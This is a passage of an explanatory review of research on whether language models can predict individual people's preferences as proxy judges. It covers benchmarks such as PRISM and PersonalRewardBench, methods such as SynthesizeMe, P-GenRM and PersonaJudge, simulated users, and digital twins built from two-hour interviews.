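GPT-4's high certainty also depended much more on useful information about the person on OpinionQA than on PRISM. The researchers repeated the test with a description that gave only the person's religion. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's confident verdicts fell from 480 to 10, and only four of those were right. On PRISM, they fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those were still right. Knowing the person's religion can't explain that accuracy. GPT-4 was mostly confident about pairs in which one reply was plainly better, and a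 generic judge would have got those right too.

Filtering on PRISM therefore selects for easy pairs more than for well-described people. A developer who used this filtering to compare two personalised assistants would discard nearly nine in ten cases, probably the ones where personal taste matters most.

The confidence cut-off doesn't carry over from one model to another. GPT-3.5 was confident about 97% of the OpinionQA cases and did no better on them than on the rest. Command R+ was confident about only two of 3,015 cases. Letting the models declare a tie did not solve the problem, because they rarely did so.

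### Better models and harder pairs

Later teams have repeated the test with models newer than GPT-4. *P-GenRM* tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, on a sample of PRISM pairs, giving it different kinds of information about the user.

| What o3 received about the person | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.4% |
| Their description of themselves and their values | 63.2% |
| Demographic facts | 63.3% |
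| The weight they give to qualities such as factuality and creativity | 63.6% |
| Their statement of how an AI should behave | 64.2% |
| That statement, those weights and a sketch of the user that o3 inferred first | 66.2% |

The totals aren't comparable with GPT-4's 73%, because Dong and colleagues used only opening replies and left out near-ties. The gains are more informative. Demographic facts added about one point, and a person's own account of what they want from an AI added less than two, even though it should be close to an ideal description. The example in *P-GenRM* suggests why. The user wants the AI to be kind, respectful and truthful, but nearly everybody wants that, so it doesn't help a model choose between two polite and accurate replies.

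In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the easy pairs. They kept PRISM users with at least five pairs, used a model to select questions on which tastes could differ, and then kept only pairs on which a panel of five model judges disagreed. On the remaining pairs, Llama 3.3 70B picked the person's preferred answer 54.4% of the time without a description and 53.9% of the time with Dong and colleagues' demographic prompt. A much smaller Llama model gained about three points from the same prompt but still reached only 55%.

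Scores are this close to 50% partly because the filter kept pairs that divide model judges, which are the pairs they find hard. The 54% is therefore weak evidence of how a proxy would do on ordinary questions. Even on these pairs, a reward model in *P-GenRM* reached 63% after training on PRISM participants' pooled choices, with no information about whose choice it was predicting. Learning what this population tends to like raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points, depending on the size of the Llama model, while demographic facts added less than one point at either size. Showing the judge a person's earlier choices helped somewhat more than demographics did.

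More recent models have been tested against a weaker standard of correctness. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from real users' questions and a list of points each user wanted the answer to cover. A model wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them. The judge had to pick the first, so the list, rather than a choice by the user, determined which answer was right.

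Without any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash picked the intended answer 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 67 to 74% of the time, and GPT-5.1 65 to 71%. Ma and colleagues attribute these scores to overlap between what one user wants and what most people want. Their human raters also found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general, scoring them about 4.4 out of 5 against 4.9 for the intended answers, so the pairs weren't perfectly matched.

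The judges became less accurate when the researchers gave them the user's ten most relevant earlier questions. When a separately trained model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. Judges apparently work better with stated criteria than with material from which they have to infer the criteria themselves.

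### 530 people and their simulations

Developers of personalised assistants usually want to know which assistant a person would prefer after talking to it, which is harder to determine than which of two replies they would pick. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, to talk to four assistants.

Three of the assistants ran on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, and the fourth ran on either that model or a larger one.

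- The base assistant was the model as Meta released it.
- The pooled assistant had further training on the ratings that all PRISM participants gave in 2023.
- The individual assistant had the same kind of training, plus a small set of numbers learned from that one participant's own ratings.
- The prompted assistant received a written description of the participant, either demographic facts alone or those facts with a summary that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM record.

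Participants talked to all four assistants side by side without knowing which was which. They did this four times: once on any subject, once about their values, once about something controversial and once about their emotional wellbeing. After talking for at least two minutes each time, they ranked the assistants and then rated them from 0 to 100.

Participants rated the individual assistant 5.8 points above the base assistant and the pooled one 4.3 points above it, so training on a participant's own data added about 1.5 points more than training on everyone's. Kirk and colleagues estimate that participants would prefer the individual assistant to the pooled one 51% of the time. The researchers suggest that people's preferences overlap enough for most users to benefit from the same training. Returning participants may also have raised much the same subjects as two years before, in which case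 the pooled training would already have covered their interests.

The prompted assistant came last, 3.6 points below the base model. Participants liked the assistant less when it was given a description of them. Length accounts for much of this, because the prompted assistant wrote the shortest replies and participants liked longer ones. The prompts were also basic and the models small, so the result doesn't show that the memory features of commercial assistants fail. The descriptions weren't obviously out of date, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 statement of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

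Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, their statement about AI behaviour and their description of their values. They tested two main conditions. In the reading condition, GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations with the four assistants and ranked the assistants as that person. In the conversation condition, GPT-4o held its own conversations with the assistants, on the same theme and for the same number of turns, and then ranked them.

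| | Kendall's tau with the person's ranking | Found the person's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, conversation condition | 0.11 | 32% |
| GPT-4o, reading condition | 0.22 | 40% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

A tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant, compared with 50% for guessing. In the conversation condition, it matched the participant on about 56% of pairs.

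The pooled scores were far closer to the human ones, with a correlation of 0.99 in the reading condition and 0.98 in the conversation condition. The conversation condition was worse at predicting individuals, but it put all four assistants in the right order, while the reading condition swapped the top two.

Participants ranked the individual assistant first about 31% of the time, so a rule that always named it would have found the favourite almost as often as GPT-4o did in the conversation condition. GPT-4o clearly beat that rule in the reading condition, but there it also had transcripts containing the participant's own messages, which may show which assistant the person was enjoying. Every version of the simulation included a description, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the description from that of the messages.

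The human figure of 69% measures how consistent people are over only a few minutes, because participants ranked and rated the assistants in the same sitting. A later retest would probably give a lower ceiling.

### Why the pooled ranking survived

GPT-4o was strongly biased toward whichever assistant came first. The order was shuffled every time, so each position should have been ranked best in about 25% of trials. Human participants came close to this, ranking the first assistant best 24% of the time and the last 29%. GPT-4o ranked the first assistant best 34% of the time and the last 15% in the reading condition, and 45% and 7% in the conversation condition.

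Shuffling let each assistant benefit from the first position equally often, so the bias cancelled out in the pooled scores, but it still affected each participant's result, depending on where their favourite was placed. Shuffling is therefore enough for a developer who wants to know which assistant is most popular. Someone who needs one person's verdict has to run the same comparison in several orders and combine the results.

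The simulated users also raised different topics from the real participants. When asked to bring up something controversial or personal, GPT-4o tended to choose stock debates such as remote work, work–life balance and universal basic income. Real participants brought up abortion, immigration to Britain and the war between Israel and the Palestinians, which safety training discourages models from raising. They also discussed news from after GPT-4o's training ended. Giving GPT-4o the participant's actual opening message did not help, and it still picked the participant's favourite answer in only about 32% of trials.

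Simulated users also wrote differently from real people. Kirk and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, score the users' messages on several traits from 1 to 10. Real people hardly ever flattered the assistant, averaging 1.2 for flattery, while simulated users averaged 3.4. Real people wrote in fragments with occasional mistakes and scored 7.3 for naturalness, against 2.3 for simulated users. Simulated users also repeated parts of their own descriptions.

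This also changed how the assistants behaved. They gave simulated users more opinions, more specific advice and slightly more flattery than they gave real people. Flattery on one side led to more on the other in human conversations, whereas a flattering simulated user made the assistant flatter less. GPT-4o was therefore ranking assistants that had behaved differently from the ones the participant had talked to.

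The position bias, the polished prose and the dated subjects are faults of GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, and of this set-up. A newer model would probably have less trouble with them and find the favourite more often. Kirk and colleagues also describe their method as relatively naive, well short of what simulators trained specifically to imitate users might achieve.

A newer model would still have the same demographic facts and the same few sentences about honesty and respect. When o3 judged PRISM pairs, it got most of its final score without any description, and human readers given the facts in OpinionQA did no better than GPT-4. None of these results comes from the strongest models of late 2026, but they all suggest that a more capable judge would get better mainly at judging answers in general, and only slightly better at judging them as the person described would.

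### Asking a judge whether an answer is personal

Some developers give a model a user profile and an answer and have it score how well the answer suits that user, instead of asking the user. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested what affects these scores.

In one experiment, the model Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 ordinary prompts twice, with no information about any user either time. The second time, it was instructed to write as if it knew the user well. A second model scored both sets of answers. The average score for personalisation rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, although there was no user to personalise for. The average score for general quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46, so the second model wasn't just rewarding better answers.

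Giving the judge a profile to check against reduced the effect but didn't remove it. With a randomly chosen profile, the answers that faked familiarity scored 5.48 and the plain ones 4.87. A much smaller Qwen model's plain answers scored only 3.41. Neither model had seen the profile, so the judge was rating the stronger model higher for personalisation because it wrote better.

Spohn and colleagues' remedy is a benchmark in which the link between people and their tastes is random. Each simulated user has traits that show in how they write, such as being enthusiastic, anxious or verbose. Answers vary along ten lines of style, such as how elaborate, gentle or persuasive they are. A hidden table of numbers, C, turns traits into preferences:

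user's preference for a style = C × user's trait

A positive number means that users with the trait want that style, and a negative one means that they want to avoid it. The judge never has to decide whether an answer suits somebody. It only scores how elaborate or gentle the answer is, and the benchmark multiplies that score by the user's preference:

reward = sum over styles of (user's preference × judge's style score)

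The researchers fill table C with new random signs for each run. Suppose an elaborate answer gets a style score of 8 and a terse one gets 2. Enthusiastic users want elaborate answers in half the runs (C = +1) and want to avoid elaborate answers in the other half (C = −1).

| | C = +1 | C = −1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always elaborate | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| Elaborate or terse, as the user prefers | +8 | −2 | 3 |
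| Always elaborate, judge adds a point to everything | +9 | −9 | 0 |
| As the user prefers, judge adds a point to everything | +9 | −3 | 3 |

An assistant that ignores the user earns nothing on average, however well it writes and however much the judge likes its style. The proof is short. If the answer doesn't depend on the user's history, then C is independent of both the trait and the judge's score, and the average of the product splits in two:

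average of (C × trait × score) = average of C × average of (trait × score) = 0

The first factor is zero because positive and negative signs are equally likely. An assistant that has learned the preferences chooses its answers in line with C, so the average no longer splits into factors and the reward can rise above zero. Spohn and colleagues checked this on their earlier answers by reversing a random half of the style scores. The plain, warm and falsely familiar answers then all scored within about 2% of the neutral midpoint, as did the smaller model's answers.

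Random preferences also make stereotypes useless. An assistant that assumes anxious people want gentle answers will be wrong as often as it is right. This is strict, because most real anxious people may well prefer gentleness, and the benchmark gives an assistant no credit for using that. The users are also simulated and differ only in style, so the benchmark can't measure whether a real person would like the result.

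It does give a clean measure of whether a method can pick up unstated preferences. The most successful method trained a small classifier on 4,000 simulated users and their scores for different answers. The classifier read a new user's earlier messages, guessed their strongest preference and passed it to Qwen3.5-27B as a plain instruction, such as "be persuasive". With two earlier conversations to read, the personalised answer was better than the ordinary one for 1.79 users for every user for whom it was worse. That ratio rose to 2.88 when Qwen was given the user's true preference, so most of the difficulty lay in working out what the user wanted. The ratio also rose with more evidence, from 1.52 with one earlier conversation to 2.21 with four.

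## Does it help to show the model the person's past judgements?

Given a description, the model has to infer a person's taste from facts about them. Past choices show that taste directly, but not the reason for it. Suppose Dilip asks how to poach an egg and prefers a reply with five numbered steps to one with three chatty paragraphs. He may like lists or short replies, or he may have noticed that the chatty reply left out the cooking time. Ryan and colleagues call this problem preference attribution. It is harder to solve with few choices, and the methods they studied often have only 5 to 15 per user.

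### From past choices to a prediction

The simplest method, which needs no training, is to put the person's past judgements in the prompt. The model receives several pairs, each with the person's verdict, and then a new pair to judge as the person would.

A model can also turn the choices into a persona. In Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, a model first guesses, without any information about the user, which answer they chose in each pair and why. SynthesizeMe discards the reasons behind wrong guesses. It does both steps for ten different random selections of pairs and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts other choices by the same user. The model then writes a short persona from those reasons. Finally, SynthesizeMe repeats the search with the persona in the prompt to find the past choices that work best as examples.

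"Dilip likes lists" should therefore be kept only if it helps predict his other choices. The check is weak, though, because a wrong reason can easily pass by luck when there are few choices to test it on. A typical user in one of Ryan and colleagues' two datasets had seven pairs, and SynthesizeMe sets aside about a fifth of them for checking, which is only one or two.

The third method is to train a reward model with a component for each user. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization (2026)* explains what goes wrong: if one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one, the two answers end up with about the same score, which suits neither user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*,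 give each user their own weights:

user's score for an answer = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + …

P(prefers A) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Each φ rates the answer on one quality, and each λ is the weight this user gives that quality. Cao and colleagues described judges with a similar formula, but they named the qualities themselves, while this program learns them from many people's choices. Suppose the qualities are brevity and warmth, and Dilip's weights are 2 and −1. A reply that rates 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth scores 2, and one that rates 0 for brevity and 1 for warmth scores −1. The difference is 3, so the model gives a 95% probability that he prefers the brief reply.

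Once the program has learned the qualities, it only has to estimate a new user's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues do this with 10 to 20 choices, each time showing the user the pair whose outcome the model is least sure of. In tests on simulated users, 15 pairs selected this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

### Annotators who explained their verdicts

In July 2026, He and colleagues tested examples in the prompt using judgements from 32 professional annotators. The annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. One task was to choose the more helpful reply, and the other, on different pairs, was to choose the more harmless one. Annotators could also answer "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, and ten people did both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, for a total of 4,200 judgements, and three people judged each pair.

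The researchers also collected information about how the annotators reached their verdicts. The interface recorded clicks, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their thinking aloud.

PersonaJudge, the method He and colleagues propose, predicts a verdict in two steps. The model first gets examples labelled "preference" or "no preference" and predicts whether the annotator would have a preference on the new pair. If so, it gets a second set of examples, all pairs on which the annotator had a preference, and picks the reply the annotator would prefer. He and colleagues drew the examples from 40 of the annotator's judgements on a task and tested the method on the other 60. They tried four models with one, two, four or eight examples, and included or left out the reasons and the click records separately, which made 64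 settings.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among three labels | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Generic judge, average of four models | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| PersonaJudge, average of 64 settings | 0.480 | 0.510 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a generic judge | 0.482 | 0.500 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with reasons | 0.581 | 0.558 |

The researchers recommend the setting in the last row. It beats the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. They chose it from the settings that scored highest on these same test pairs, so the real gain is probably somewhat smaller.

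Part of the gain may come from the models learning to answer "neutral" more often, rather than learning the annotator's taste. The annotators answered "neutral" on 44% of the harmlessness pairs, while the generic judges did so on only 1 or 2%. A judge that never answers "neutral" can be right on at most 56% of those pairs, however well it understands the annotator. Showing the models examples raised their share of neutral verdicts to between 10 and 20%, and anybody's examples might have raised it too.

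### Why reasons helped and click records hurt

| What each example contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.489 | 0.501 |
| Verdict and click record | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Verdict and spoken reasons | 0.505 | 0.537 |
| Verdict, click record and reasons | 0.469 | 0.510 |

Spoken reasons directly address the problem of preference attribution. If Dilip says he chose the numbered steps because he was standing at the stove, the model doesn't have to infer which of five explanations is right. The annotators gave their reasons after deciding, so some may be rationalisations, but a rationalisation can still help predict the next verdict if the person keeps using it. On harmlessness, the advantage of reasons over verdicts alone is small enough that it could be due to chance.

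A click record is much less informative about why someone chose a reply. It lists screen positions and times, and a long pause over one reply could mean that the person was interested, confused or interrupted. Adding the record lengthened the prompt and made predictions worse, even when the prompt also included the reasons. He et al. caution that this result applies to raw logs. A short summary, such as how often the annotator reread each reply, might work better.

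The explanations are the useful information, but they also take the longest to collect. An annotator took just under a minute to give a verdict and about five minutes to explain it, while the click record took no extra time. Eight explained examples therefore take about three quarters of an hour. Four would be almost as good, since accuracy hardly rose between four examples and eight.

### Did the examples teach the model about the person?

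He and colleagues tested whether the examples taught the model about the individual annotator or only about the task. They compared its predictions for the same pair when it saw the annotator's own examples and when it saw another annotator's. Predictions made with the annotator's own examples scored higher, at 0.477 against 0.450 on harmlessness and 0.515 against 0.471 on helpfulness, so the model had learned something about the individual. On harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example, but it reached four points with eight. On helpfulness, it was about four points however many examples the model saw.

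The researchers also looked at the verdicts where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the pair. These were 20% of the harmlessness verdicts and 23% of the helpfulness verdicts. A predictor that always gives the majority verdict gets all of these wrong. PersonaJudge got 36.7% and 36.0% of them right, which He and colleagues take as evidence that it captures individual judgement, but random guessing among three labels would get 33.3%. PersonaJudge did depart from the majority more often on these pairs, but they may be harder, and a generic judge might also depart from the majority more often on harder pairs. The comparison with other people's examples is better evidence that PersonaJudge captures individual judgement.

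Always giving each annotator's own most frequent label did about as well. These are the scores on pairs where at least two of the three annotators agreed:

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label overall | 0.451 | 0.343 |
| Each person's own most frequent label | 0.502 | 0.464 |
| PersonaJudge, average of 64 settings | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| Majority verdict on the pair | 0.798 | 0.767 |

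PersonaJudge's lead on helpfulness could be due to chance. The majority verdict's score is inflated because the majority includes the person's own vote. The recommended setting scores eight or nine points higher than always predicting each person's most frequent label, but again the researchers picked that setting after seeing the scores.

The design of the prompt may explain some of this failure. When there is more than one example, PersonaJudge shows equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral verdicts in the first step. An annotator who answers "neutral" 80% of the time and one who does so 20% both appear to do it half the time. The prompt therefore hides how often each person answers "neutral", which is the habit that makes the simple predictor work. Stating each person's usual proportions in the prompt would be easy to try.

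### Who was hard to simulate?

PersonaJudge's average accuracy ranged from 0.375 to 0.565 across annotators on harmlessness, and more widely on helpfulness, from 0.386 to 0.655. Annotators who often answered "neutral" were harder to predict, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between neutral answers and accuracy was −0.89, compared with −0.27 on harmlessness. Annotators who often disagreed with the other two people judging the same pairs were harder to predict on both tasks.

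PersonaJudge was least accurate for people with unusual tastes, who most need a proxy judge. A generic judge will often do for someone who agrees with the majority. However, He and colleagues didn't ask the annotators to judge any pairs a second time, so some of the hard cases may be people whose own judgements are inconsistent.

Examples also made some predictions worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched one annotator's harmlessness verdicts 60% of the time as a generic judge, but only 49% with examples. For another annotator, its accuracy rose from 18% to an average of 63%. Among the ten people who did both tasks, how easy a person was to predict on one task correlated only weakly with how easy they were to predict on the other (0.18). Their tendency to answer "neutral" was more consistent across the two tasks (a correlation of 0.73).

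### Contested choices by chatbot users

Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from choices that people made in their own conversations, whereas professional annotators judge conversations that other people had. The choices came from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two unnamed chatbots. The filters already described for PRISM removed most of both datasets.

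| Pairs left (users) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions on which tastes could differ | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs that divided the model judges | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The second filter removed requests such as sorting a list of numbers. In some of the pairs that the last filter removed, one answer was obviously better. In others, the user had apparently picked nonsense by mistake or as a joke.

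The test then used each user's later choices, with the earlier ones available to the judge. Here is how often Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested, picked the answer the user had chosen:

| What the model had | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| A persona inferred from past choices | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
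| Both | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Training on everyone's choices | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| The same training, with personas and past choices | 72.2% | 63.4% |

Showing past choices helped by three to five points, and adding the inferred persona gave no further improvement. A smaller Llama model did benefit from personas. When it used improved instructions for writing them, its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with a persona alone, and to 61.6% with both a persona and examples. The Chatbot Arena figures are uncertain by about four points either way, and by more for the trained models.

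The personas were probably too general. Ryan and colleagues had another model check whether each PRISM persona matched its user's own statement of what they wanted from an AI. The checking model found a match for 56% of the 70B model's personas, compared with 46 to 47% when it used a random user's statement instead. The most common themes in the Chatbot Arena personas were analytical depth, structured information and curiosity, which would describe many people who test chatbots for fun.

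Models also read too much into what people ask. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model list facts about real chatbot users from their conversations, and paid people to check the lists. The most common problem in the doubtful entries was overgeneralisation, such as turning a single translation request into "is learning French". The model also mistook invented details for facts about the user, such as the five years of marketing experience in a made-up cover letter. The checkers found fault much more often with lists drawn from real conversations than with lists drawn from conversations written by models. A small program trained on the checkers' verdicts caught most of the bad entries. In a trial on 250 entries, having the model revise those the program flagged raised the acceptance rate from 58% to over 90%.

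Training on everyone's choices helped far more than anything in the prompt. The trained model learned from over 20,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, while a prompted judge was given a handful from one user. Ryan and colleagues found that each extra past choice in the prompt added about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena, so personal data might eventually help as much for people who use a chatbot for years. They found no such trend on PRISM, where users had at most six conversations and extra pairs often covered the same subject.

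### Adding the individual to the crowd

A personalised method should therefore beat a model trained on pooled choices, but most don't. *P-GenRM* compared several, all built on the same small Llama model. Three reward models with a component for each user or group scored about 57 or 58% on both datasets, against 67.2% and 63.3% for the pooled model. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the pooled model could also learn from the users whom Ryan and colleagues had filtered out.

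The reward model in *P-GenRM* did beat it. For each new question, it reads a sample of the user's past choices and writes a persona to fit the situation, since the same person may want short answers while driving and long ones at home. It then lists criteria, weights them, and scores both answers. *P-GenRM* first trained the model on worked examples from OpenAI's o3, keeping only those that reached the right verdict. It then rewarded the model for picking the user's choice and for covering what the user had said they wanted, and finished with progressively harder pairs.

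| Small Llama model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled choices | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Trained to infer a persona and criteria | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| The same, averaging 16 attempts and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| The same, using only 8 similar users | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The model in the second row scores 5.5 points higher than the pooled model on Chatbot Arena and two points higher on PRISM. Not all of this gain comes from knowing the individual, because the model also learned from everyone's choices during training and reasons in writing before it gives a score. Averaging many attempts also reduces random errors, which would help even a judge with no information about the user.

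The last row, where the model saw only the choices of similar users, is more informative. Accuracy fell by six to eight points, so the model was clearly using the person's own record. But the drop probably exaggerates how much that record helps. The researchers had trained the model to rely on whatever choices it received, so other people's choices could mislead it, and it was less accurate than the pooled model, which received no one's choices.

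Across the results on real choices, a person's record adds somewhere between two and six points over a good predictor without it, which is more than demographic facts usually add. The best model is still wrong on about a third of the contested PRISM pairs, although nobody knows how often the users would repeat their own choices on pairs this close.

### Preferences invented by a model

In all the scores so far, a verdict is correct when it matches what a real person chose. Many personalised methods are tested differently. *PerSPL (2026)* sorts its four benchmarks by whether their users are real. Chatbot Arena and a collection of summaries from Reddit have real users, but in the other two each "user" is a set of randomly chosen weights.

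A practical reason for this is that PRISM participants each had their own conversations, and it is much easier to learn which qualities divide people when many people judge the same pair. To get round this, Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the participants, which gave them 50 verdicts per question. Given ten answers from a new simulated user, their method produced replies that a language model judged better than the ordinary ones 80% of the time.

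Such a result shows that the method can recover a role-playing model's preferences. A test of a proxy judge is supposed to show whether those preferences match the participant's, so researchers can't assume that they do. Kirk and colleagues did check this by running their simulated users alongside the real participants.

The errors add up in a simple way. Suppose a method agrees with the role-player on a proportion a of pairs, and the role-player agrees with the real person on a proportion b. With two options, the method matches the person when both agreements hold or both fail. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

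agreement with the person = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A method's score against a role-player, taken alone, is almost no guide to how often the method would match the real person. For example, a method might match the role-player on 85% of pairs, while the role-player matches the person on only 60%. If their errors are unrelated, the method would match the person on 57% of pairs (0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40). If the errors are related, the figure could be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

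Simulated users are also easier to learn from than real people. Shenfeld and colleagues built another set by giving each user two traits from a short list, such as preferring concise or formal answers. A method that fits a few stable weights to each user will do well here, because each user's preferences are few and fixed. Real people change their minds, care about different things on different days, and sometimes click the wrong button.

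Personalized RewardBench, by Ma and colleagues, is a less extreme case. Its 2,830 questions came from real users, but the correct answer to each is based on the user's list of points to cover, not on which answer the user chose. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the answers, picked the intended one 98 to 99% of the time when it had the list and at most 76% of the time without it. The benchmark is therefore a useful test of whether a model can work out the list from the user's earlier questions. It can't show which answer the user would have preferred, since someone may want a point covered and still choose a shorter or kinder answer.

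Even that narrower task is hard. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena choices and tested each on three subjects, with and without the user's history. The history raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but lowered it in 10 of the 15 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark is more useful to developers than PersonalRewardBench because it better predicts which reward models will lead to good personalised answers. Their evidence is a ranking of six reward models. A language model judged the final answers by the same kind of list that defined the benchmark's correct choices, so you would expect its judgements to agree with the benchmark results whether or not the users would have liked the answers.

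Two smaller studies asked people directly. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers choose between two answers to each of 30 questions. Their method learned from the first 15 choices and then personalised one of the two answers to each remaining question. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, give or take about ten points. That is encouraging for so few choices, but some of the preference may reflect a style that most of the volunteers liked. Showing each volunteer answers personalised for someone else would have tested for this.

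The other result was worse. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want (2026)* asked users of a personalised research tool which parts of its output they liked and disliked, then had four language models predict their answers. The models had six labelled examples and the same material as the users, including the papers the users had picked to represent their interests. Users liked twice as many outputs as they disliked, so always predicting "liked" would be right two times out of three. None of the four models did better than that kind of guess.

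## Do interviews, questionnaires or personal writing let a model answer as the person would?

Few people have rated enough AI answers for a model to learn their taste. But most could talk about themselves for an hour, and many have filled in long questionnaires or written hundreds of posts online. Digital twins are models given this more general material, in the hope that with enough of it they can answer new questions as the person would.

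### Two hours of interview

In the summer of 2024, the 1,052 Americans in Park and colleagues' study each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The script was a slightly shortened version of one that other researchers had written for the American Voices Project, a national interview study. Using an existing script reduced the risk of fitting the interview to the test. The interview starts with the person's life story and moves on to subjects such as work, health, race and experiences of arrest. A language model added about 82 follow-up questions per person, and the average participant spoke some 6,500 words.

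Participants also answered the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money. In one game, they got $5 and decided how much to give to another participant. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives up to four questions and material about one participant, and has to answer as that person would. Park and colleagues compared five kinds of material. The "survey answers" in the table below are the person's answers to the General Social Survey and the personality questionnaire, except those the model has to predict. Personality errors are in points on a 1-to-5 scale, and game errors are on a 0-to-1 scale.

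| What the model had | Survey answers matched | Error on personality traits | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Age, gender, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| *No model: the sample's most common or average answer* | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
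| *No model: the person, two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The first version of the study, from 2024, reported a normalised accuracy of about 85% on the survey. In the current version, the interview reaches 87%, and the interview and survey answers together reach 92%. The five demographic facts alone reach 76%, so a high score doesn't show that the model nearly replicates the person. From that baseline, the interview closes 47% of the gap to people's own consistency, and the combination closes 65%. These are still large gains, much larger than any a persona has added when a model judges chatbot replies.

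A stronger model did not make the interviews more valuable. Opus 5.5 matched about four percentage points more survey answers than GPT-4o, the model in the first version, but it did so with every kind of material. The combined material beat demographic facts by 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 with Opus 5.5. Part of the improvement is probably because Opus 5.5 answers more consistently. When Park and colleagues ran the interview simulations twice, GPT-4o gave the same answer on 79% of questions and Opus 5.5 on 96%. Once they corrected for this, the two models' correlations with people's answers were indistinguishable.

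### What people had said, and what the model could work out

Some of the gain comes from finding answers that people had given in passing. One participant mentioned being on disability for about 17 years, so they have no supervisor at work. Another said they hardly ever miss an election, so they probably voted in 2016. A third didn't trust banks and preferred credit unions, which is a good clue to their confidence in banks.

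According to a review of 200 of the transcripts by Opus 5.5, the answers that people had stated or implied were mostly about facts and how they describe themselves. The other columns of this table give Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

| Subject of the question | Stated or implied in the interview | Interview | Survey answers | Both | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
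| Facts and behaviour | 70% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Self-descriptions | 72% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Political attitudes and votes | 26% | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 24% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

Each source is most useful for predicting the kind of information it contains. Life stories help a model predict the facts of a person's life, and answers about attitudes help it predict other attitudes. A proxy judge mostly has to predict tastes and opinions, which the simulations built from interviews predicted worst.

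On questions whose answers participants had neither stated nor clearly implied in their interviews, simulations based on the interviews were still about five points more accurate than those based on demographics. Park and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this.

The language model's ability to read the transcripts also matters. A conventional statistical model given a numerical digest of each transcript matched only 61.6% of survey answers, no better than the same kind of model given demographic facts. A conventional model given people's other survey answers did much better, but it needed about 200 other participants' answers to each question to match the interview simulations. A researcher who can put a question to 200 people may therefore not need to interview the others for two hours each, provided everyone has filled in a long survey.

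Interviews also keep most of their benefit when much of the transcript is removed. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of the questions and replies in each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the way people talked contributed little. A 24-minute interview might still do worse than the shortened transcripts, because the remaining fifth came from all over a two-hour conversation, whereas a short interview would have to leave subjects out or rush through them.

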